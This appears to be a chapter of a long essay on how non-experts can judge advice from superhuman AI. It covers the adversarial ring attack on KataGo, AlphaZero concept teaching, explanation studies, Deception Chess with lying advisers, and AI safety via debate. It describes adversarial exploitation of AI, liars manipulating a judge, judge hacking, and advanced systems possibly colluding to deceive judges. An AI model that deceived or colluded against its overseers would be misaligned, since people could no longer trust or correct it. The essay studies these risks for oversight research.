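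Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it could not see the network's internal settings. During games, it could make only legal Go moves.

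The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness.

A connected group of stones in Go is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The new attacker first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones, which the attacker then gradually surrounds. KataGo could save the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture, so asking the program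 how confident it was would have given false reassurance.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

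More search did help. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move after examining 1,600 possibilities, it found a correct move in eight of them when the team let it examine 500,000. But the fully trained attacker set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against the version of KataGo that searched 10 million positions, KataGo's last chance to escape came on average more than eight moves before the capture. This is a version of the horizon effect described earlier, made worse because KataGo also misjudged the positions at the ends of the lines it searched.

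Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several leading programs.

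A second opinion from one of those programs would not be independent, because they learned in much the same way as KataGo and have the same weakness. That doesn't cast doubt on move 37, which involved no such ring.

### Attempts to repair it

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this fix would hold against new attackers, and tried two other defences. The first was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The second was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the network design was causing the weakness.

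| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Pelrine's attempts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Won at 512 positions after more than 20 tries |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Won only when the program barely searched |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Won on the third try, against the December network at 4,096 positions |
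| Nine-round defender | Small ring | 65,536 | 42% | None reported |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Won at 65,536 positions, the easiest of these attacks |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and revives a dead enemy group, also failed against deeper search. But each defended program often lost to at least one new attacker.

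The programs learned strikingly little from the examples. To a human, a large ring and a small ring are the same trick, and knowing how to answer one is nearly enough to answer them all. Tseng and colleagues found a position on a small board in which the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning, although Black was winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that ring fights combine so many variations that it is hopeless to train on every kind separately.

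The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has trained further since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a recent version, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains. Researchers still use the program as a yardstick. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. It uses games that KataGo played against itself to check that the measure stays stable when KataGo searches more. This check is sensible for ordinary positions, but it could easily miss an error that never comes up in such games.

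Programs that learn by self-play are also fragile in some much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that an attacker who could delete some of a program's legal moves did far more damage by choosing them carefully than by deleting them at random. No opponent in Go can do this, so the KataGo results are more worrying.

### What thousands of wins leave out

People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. That is because dangerous rings are very rare in normal play. A sensible player doesn't spend half the game building one, because the plan would lose to a competent human. Self-play doesn't expose the weakness either, because the program only meets an opponent that plays the way it does.

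A small calculation gives an idea of how little the record could show. Suppose that a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 100,000, and that the program loses every time. The chance that no ring appears in 10,000 games is

0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A program that handled rings perfectly would certainly not lose to one in those games. By Bayes' rule, 10,000 games without such a loss multiply the odds that the program can handle rings by 1 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1. The games are excellent evidence that the program beats ordinary opponents, but they barely change the odds that it can handle rings.

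How often the program loses depends on how often the dangerous position arises and what the program does then. The position arises very rarely against ordinary opponents, but an attacker can make it arise in almost every game. A company's rivals can also look for the situation its strategy handles worst, so a record earned before they started looking may not last. The records of investors and chief executives similarly become less reliable guides when conditions change.

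A lay judge can therefore ask who has tried to make the adviser fail, and how hard they tried. Finding the ring attack took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, but someone who has never played Go can be taught to count the final score and see that KataGo lost.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Two of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round defender won only 4 and 5 per cent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Someone who had seen only those two results might reasonably have called the defender safe. But the attacker that won 42 per cent of games did so when the defender searched sixteen times as many positions.

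## AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters and the value of explanations

Kasparov and the commentators on move 37 had to guess why a machine had played as it did. Extracting the program's reasons and teaching them to these experts would have helped. Researchers have since tried this with chess grandmasters, with some success. But grandmasters are not lay judges, and experiments with ordinary people suggest that a reason often makes them more willing to accept advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

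### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with search. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. PNAS published the final version in 2025.

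*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had not been trained on human games. This gave some reason to hope that unfamiliar concepts might be readable too. A more recent result for a different chess network is less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

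When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which produces 16,384 numbers. They represent a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in a layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

In an invented example, the position after AlphaZero's chosen move produces the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and the position after a rejected move produces 4, 1 and 1. With weights of 0, 1 and 0, the chosen move scores 5 and the rejected one scores 1. These weights might stand for something that the chosen move increases, such as the activity of White's pieces.

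The method compares whole lines of play. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and several inferior ones. A computer then looks for the smallest total weights that give the preferred line a higher score at every step, which leaves most weights at zero. A concept may also be something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, and then that line must score lower. The team took its positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because they wanted ideas that the program had learned late in training.

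This produces many sets of weights, and most are useless. Some describe things that every chess player knows, and others fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

They first tested whether a weaker program could learn the concept. They collected positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

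The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in human grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 10,000 candidates would shrink to 240 after the first filter and about 175 after the second. The test is reasonable, but it cannot prove that no human ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues say that a new chess concept will nearly always be related to old ones.

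### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The pupils were four grandmasters, including former and current world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and the lines behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

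| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the counts come to 9.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This detour weakens the shelter of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, although it looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and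 two of four afterwards.

All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is thin. Results went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two. If the lessons had done nothing, and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight or more rises would be

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. It is hard to see how they got such a small error. Any 13 whole-number changes that follow this pattern of rises and falls and add up to the table's 11 extra puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32.

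A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. The players may have done better because they had learned to expect strange moves and look for them. The team acknowledges this possibility but argues that players of this class routinely look for hidden ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the team assigned puzzles to sets at random and had only four per concept. A control group of other grandmasters could have tested these explanations by spending the same time on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the final test. The team made this comparison for its machine student. It would have been hard to arrange for grandmasters because so few players are this strong, and the team calls the result a proof of concept.

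The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero. That is a sensible standard when AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but it means they were learning to predict its moves, which isn't quite the same as learning why those moves are right.

Still, the masters in Michie's story saw the endgame table's moves for hours and got no general idea from them, while these four may have learned something they could use in positions they had never seen, without anyone putting the idea into words. Schut and colleagues offer descriptions of their own, such as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but warn that these may miss much of the concept. So an expert can perhaps acquire a reason that nobody can state. A company director who doesn't play chess could not have learned anything from the same puzzles. The director would have had to ask a grandmaster whether the bishop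 move made sense, and the grandmaster would have chosen a different move before the lesson.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go records allow a much larger test. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, and compared the move with the one the program would have played. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

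The timing makes it likely that the programs contributed to the improvement, especially after so many decades of records, but it doesn't show that players understood the reasons. Someone who memorises a program's opening moves will score well on this measure, and the program may already have played a move that is new in human play. Shin and colleagues write only that the programs "may have prompted" players to abandon traditional strategies. Marc Lanctot, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), makes the stronger claim that human play improved because of the machines' creative moves.

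Professional players need to understand moves rather than just copy them, because an opponent may leave the memorised line. These results are also indirectly encouraging for lay judges such as board members. If professionals have become better at their job after years of working with a machine adviser, a board can ask them about the machine's next proposal and get a more useful answer than they could have given at the start.

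### A strong move for a weak partner

A player who copies a single strong move may end up worse off, because they must then find the next one themselves. Browne had a won ending against Belle but could not win it in time. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studies this problem in team versions of chess, in which a powerful program shares the play with a much weaker one. Ordinary chess engines were poor partners because their builders designed them to find nearly perfect moves without allowing for a teammate's later mistakes. The researchers built programs that allowed for those mistakes. These programs were weaker than a leading AlphaZero-style engine at normal chess but did better in the team games.

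A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a plan is worth +3 if the partner finds three difficult follow-up moves, and −2 if the partner misses any of them. A simpler plan is worth +1 regardless. The strong engine assumes correct play and chooses the difficult plan. If the partner finds each difficult move 70 per cent of the time, the chance of finding all three is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, and the plan is worth

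0.343 × 3 − 0.657 × 2 ≈ −0.29.

The partner would have to find each move about 84 per cent of the time before the difficult plan became the better choice.

The partners in those experiments were programs, so the results are weak evidence of how a person would do. But other work on chess also suggests that players of different strengths need different help. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, and recommends simpler advice for beginners and intermediate players. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) examines when an assistant should step in with a move. The best moments to intervene were strongly associated with an exposed enemy king for weak players but not for strong ones, possibly because strong players can deliver the checkmate themselves.

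A board is like the weaker partner when it approves a strategy that its own managers must carry out for years. It should want to know how much worse the plan will do if they make their usual mistakes. An adviser can answer that without explaining why the plan is best, and the directors probably know more than the adviser about what their managers can do.

### Reasons that persuade

Most people who receive advice have no time for a course of puzzles. They get a sentence or a page of reasons and must accept or reject the advice. For years, researchers hoped that such reasons would let people catch a machine's mistakes.

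Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three sets of problems with a system about as accurate as the participants. If the system had been much more accurate, anything that made people follow it would have looked like an improvement. People with the system did better than either the people or the system alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

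More recent systems explain themselves in fluent English, which could make people better or worse at judging their answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to read an explanation, but most didn't know enough to solve the problems, so they were close to lay judges. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Some saw only the answers, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

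| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

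"Full reasoning" here means the text the model wrote while working towards its answer, which may not accurately show how it reached that answer.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning did as well as the arguments for and against. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw the full reasoning were right slightly more often, at 58.9 per cent against 56.7. The main strength of the two-sided arguments was that they made people reject wrong answers, which matters a lot if a bad decision does more harm than a missed opportunity. But each group had only 25 people, who gave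 about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, and the full reasoning only 56.5 per cent of the time. Yet a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, given only the answer to defend, so the argument could not have shown how the first model reached it. The feeling of having understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

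Even empty explanations may satisfy people. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers simple chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. One group saw useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Another saw empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. A third group saw none. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. If they are right, a board can infer very little about the quality of an explanation from feeling better after a presentation.

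### Reasons that can be checked

Explanations sometimes reduce misplaced trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that this depends on how much effort checking takes. A person who gets advice can accept it, work out the answer alone or use the explanation to check it. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the problem, a busy person will skip it and accept the advice. If the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check, reading it is worth the effort. Participants in the study solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Finding the exit of a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it runs into a wall. Under conditions like these, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation.

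Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation is useful to a decision-maker only so far as it lets that person verify the answer, whether or not it describes the machine's real reasoning. On this view, the disappointing experiments failed because the explanations did not help people check the answers, and for most tasks no explanation could. The multipliers that proved the workshop's plan optimal do allow such a check, as does a marked path through a maze. But a director who reads a paragraph on why a merger will create value still cannot verify that it will.

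This is a good account of why the two sets of results differ, but the word "only" is too strong. In the exam experiment, people who could not solve a problem still judged somewhat better when they saw the reasoning. Some may have noticed a contradiction or a step that made no sense. Readers can occasionally find a fault in an argument even if they could never have confirmed that it was sound, just as a single losing line refutes a chess strategy that nobody could read in full. Lay judges may therefore get more out of an explanation if they look for reasons to say no rather than yes.

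Fok and Weld also separate two standards for judging a decision to rely on advice. The first is whether the advice turned out to be right, and the second is whether relying on it was a sensible policy given what the person knew about the adviser. A patient who follows an excellent doctor's advice meets the second standard even if the treatment fails. Most of the experiments use the first, which is fair when researchers know the answers. But when the person can't check the advice, the second is usually the only standard they could have met.

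Another approach is to have the machine report how unsure it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, but lists several studies in which uncertainty information helped people notice unreliable advice or made them rely on it less. *Show me the evidence* (2026) proposes that a fact-checking system should explain why it is uncertain, which could point readers to possible inconsistencies in its predictions. This would be useful as long as the machine is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, but KataGo was more than 99 per cent confident while losing to a beginner's trick.

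### What people and machines achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experiments, measuring differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people working with a machine did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when people were better than the machine, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was better.

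Most of those experiments used older systems. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI and hardly overlaps with the first collection. It found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and their results varied widely. The researchers also used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, and checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

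AutoAnalysis also found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave an explanation. This finding and that of Bansal and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. For example, someone might be right 70 per cent of the time without help, and follow good and bad advice equally often because they can't tell them apart. When they reject the advice, they use their own answer, which is still right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they end up right.

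| Adviser is right | Person follows 60% of advice | Person follows 80% | Person follows all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 58% | 54% | 50% |

Suppose an explanation only raises the share of advice a person follows from 60 to 80 per cent. The person's results improve by 4 points with the strong adviser and fall by 4 points with the weak one. An experiment with a strong machine would therefore find that explanations help, even though nobody had become better at spotting errors. The top row also matches the pattern in both meta-analyses, where the person does better with the advice than without it, but not as well as the machine would have done alone.

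This may not fully explain the finding. Vaccaro and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory, and they did not correct for making many of them. Studies that include explanations may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

For a board, the calculation implies that if the adviser is better than the directors at this kind of decision, and they can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, rejecting its recommendations makes the company worse off on average. Their review helps only if they know something the adviser doesn't or can catch some of its errors. AutoAnalysis offers a little support for splitting the work instead, since combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. Directors could decide what the company wants and what risks it will not take, and leave the adviser to work out the strategy. They would still have to establish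 that the adviser is better at this kind of decision, which an explanation that merely sounds good cannot show.

People don't always judge this well even when they have the evidence. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, they moved further towards the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living were an exception. They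 gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

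## Deception Chess and debate between advisers

The advisers in most of those experiments could be wrong, but they were not trying to harm the people they advised. A board can't always assume this of its advisers. In 2023 members of the internet forum LessWrong tested an extreme case of this problem with chess. A weak player chose the moves against a computer while three stronger players advised him. One adviser wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. Yudkowsky had proposed the idea as a model of people taking advice from AI systems that may be lying, and a member who writes as Zane organised two games.

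### A liar's good advice

*Deception Chess*, Zane's 2023 account of the first game, puts the player, Alex, at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player that Zane guessed would rate 1200 to 1300. At the midpoints of those ranges, the standard rating formula predicts that Alex alone would score about 9 per cent of the points against Komodo, and an adviser about 85 per cent. The four people talked in an online chat and used about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

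White's first big mistake came on move 17, when Alex pushed a pawn to d6. Adam, one of the liars, had suggested it. Zane, the honest adviser, had considered two replies that were good for White and missed the one Komodo played, so Alex heard almost no objection.

On move 21 Alex could put his queen on d5, an active square, or on d3, a quieter one. Zane recommended d5. The other liar, Aphyer, warned that Black might trap the queen there and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Aphyer privately thought d5 was clearly best, and described the warning as "fomenting random unfalsifiable worries". Alex chose d3. The players later checked the game with a chess engine and found that Black could have trapped the queen on d5, so the insincere warning had saved Alex from what Aphyer called a potentially game-losing blunder.

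On move 30, Alex again nearly failed to benefit from Zane's honesty. Advancing a pawn to f7 would have led to a simple winning endgame, but nobody trusted the move because it looked like a sacrifice. Alex moved the queen instead and still won, because Komodo had just given away a pawn and then made another simple mistake.

Adam confessed near the end, which left two candidates for the honest adviser. After more than two hours of conversation, Alex put 70 per cent on Aphyer. He was wrong, and giving each candidate 50 per cent would have been more accurate.

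Alex mostly tried to judge the moves rather than the people. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided risky positions even when they pressed him. He wrote that comparing the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of a good one himself. His success was real, but it is weak evidence about resisting deception because he faced little of it. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build up trust and betray Alex later, but the game ended first. Aphyer thinks 15 more moves would quite likely have been enough. An adviser with such a plan gives up very little by building a good track record before the important decision.

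Adam, who attacked sooner, had a different problem. He proposed a poor king move and everyone disliked it, but he felt he had to keep proposing it. He thought backing down would look suspicious, since an honest adviser would hardly change his mind because two suspected liars disagreed with him.

### A loss against honest advice

Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played the second game against Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at a somewhat generous 1400. His three advisers were all rated about 1900 on the same site. The game again had a three-hour limit.

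Max had trouble with chess notation, which changed at least one of his moves. On move 15 the advisers told him to push a pawn to h6, but he pushed one to g6. He probably misread them on move 2 as well. On move 17 Conor Bekaert, the honest adviser, strongly urged him to exchange queens, but Max followed the two liars, Blake Young and Henri Lemoine, and moved a knight instead.

On move 22 that knight could capture a rook, and Blake told Max to take it. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the group believed it was running out of time, and Max took the rook at once. White then captured his queen, which the knight had been protecting two moves earlier. Max could have exchanged queens first and still taken the rook. White gave checkmate on move 34, with only a little over two of the game's three hours used.

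Max, who lost, said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He had not understood that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he named Henri as the other with 90 per cent confidence. Alex won despite misidentifying the honest adviser. Max may have become sure about Blake only after losing the queen. Either way, knowing which advisers to distrust is of limited use to a player who has no time to work out what to do instead.

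### What two games can show

One win and one loss are almost no evidence of how often a weak player would succeed. Two games would split evenly 50 per cent of the time if the true chance of winning were 50 per cent, and 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) if it were 20 or 80 per cent. Zane found the pattern worrying, but the games also differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't conclude from them that the larger gap in skill caused the loss.

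Zane counted the confusion over notation as a flaw in the experiment. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who take advice on unfamiliar subjects are always confused about something, and that good advisers should anticipate it. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the squares would lose even with three honest advisers. Both commenters have a point. A few games with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the loss was due to lying, but nobody played any, and Zane never organised a third game.

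The shared clock is harder to excuse, because a liar can raise doubts in less time than an honest adviser needs to answer them, and both use up the player's time. Many boards have approved deals late at night under similar pressure. But more time would make chess too easy a test, because advisers who disagree about a move could play out the continuation in front of the player. Richard Willis's 2023 exercise, *AI debate*, avoided long games by letting readers judge written arguments about single positions.

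### Oracles that may want the player to lose

Three years before these games, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a version with machine advisers in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. The advisers are oracles, programs that can only send messages. At the start of a game, the player receives one oracle that is far better at chess than he is. He knows the odds that it is friendly or hostile, but not which it is.

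Sometimes even a probable liar is worth obeying. In the paper's simplest example, there is a prize behind one of several doors and only the oracle knows where. With ten doors a guess succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so the player should follow the oracle whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 10 per cent. In chess he has more to lose. Suppose he would win half his games alone, 95 per cent by obeying a friendly oracle and 5 per cent by obeying a hostile one. If p is the chance that the oracle is friendly, blind obedience pays when

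0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.5,

which means p must be above 50 per cent. If his position is already so bad that he would win only 10 per cent of the time alone, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. A failing company may be in a similar position when it listens to an adviser whom a healthy one would show the door.

Miller and colleagues were more interested in cases where blind obedience works badly and the player has to choose which advice to accept. They wanted to train the oracles and an artificial player together, then see how likely the oracle had to be friendly before the player listened at all. They left others to build this, but they foresaw much of what happened in Zane's games. A hostile oracle has to give some good advice to earn trust, which may leave the player with a position he can win unaided. It can also say anything a friendly oracle could say to prove its good intentions.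 A friendly oracle has to avoid strong moves that look bad, and Zane wondered afterwards whether recommending the pawn advance on move 30 had been a mistake for this reason.

### How debate shortens the tree

Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile oracle argue in front of the player. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had made a similar proposal in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which one told the truth. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

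Suppose an adviser claims that White is safe for the next eight turns whatever Black does. Reading the complete defence would take a person about 12 years at the pace assumed earlier. In a debate, the opponent names the Black reply he considers strongest, the adviser names White's answer, and they continue to the eighth turn, so the judge has only one line to examine. The adviser can answer every reply if the claim is true, but the opponent has replies that no answer can meet if it is false. A line the adviser chose alone would show almost nothing, because he could have given Black weak moves.

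The same thing can happen in a boardroom. A consultant says that a new factory will pay for itself in six years. A rival objects that the forecast assumes cheap electricity. The consultant points to a supply contract, and the rival answers that it expires in year three. The directors can check that date in the contract themselves, even though none of them could have built the forecast.

The theoretical result in the 2018 paper uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require. A judge who has a realistic amount of computing time and reads a record from a single adviser can settle problems in the class NP. One such problem is whether any delivery schedule meets every deadline, because the adviser can supply a schedule for the judge to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, including who wins many kinds of game under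 perfect play. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

"Perfect" is a demanding assumption, because an honest debater might have to search the whole tree to find the right reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes later theoretical work on debates in which the honest side needs only a practical amount of computing, even against a liar that uses far more. The debaters must also be real opponents, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

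### When the judge cannot assess the last step

If a chess line stops short of checkmate, one debater may say that White's pieces are more active and the other that Black's pawns are stronger, and the judge must still choose between two experts on a question he can't assess himself. Max's advisers had this problem for much of the second game. Max could follow them for only a move or two, so they argued from general principles, and Conor found it hard to show why his principles applied and the liars' did not. In the factory debate, the rival might have said that customers would refuse a price rise of 8 per cent, and no document in the room could have settled that.

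If the judge makes predictable mistakes, a dishonest debater can also steer the argument towards them. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described another failure in 2020, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an adviser supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest rival may be certain that the conclusion is false, but has to choose a step to attack, and will pick a sound one 99 times in 100. The judge then sees the challenge fail, just as it would if all 100 steps were sound. Researchers have designed protocols to reduce this risk, but any long business forecast has many steps where an adviser could make such an error, even without lying.

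### Experiments up to 2024

In a small test in the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

Most later experiments used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate such questions. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, against 48. These are large gains, but debaters who quote the relevant passage are partly just finding evidence. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see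 the passage too. A director with one evening to read 900 pages is in much the same position as these judges, so the result may be more useful to boards than its critics allow.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

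Consultancy is easy for debate to beat because experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, but it resembles a board that hears one adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In another study it describes, the hardest baseline for debate to beat was double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate argument for each answer and neither side replies to the other.

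### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

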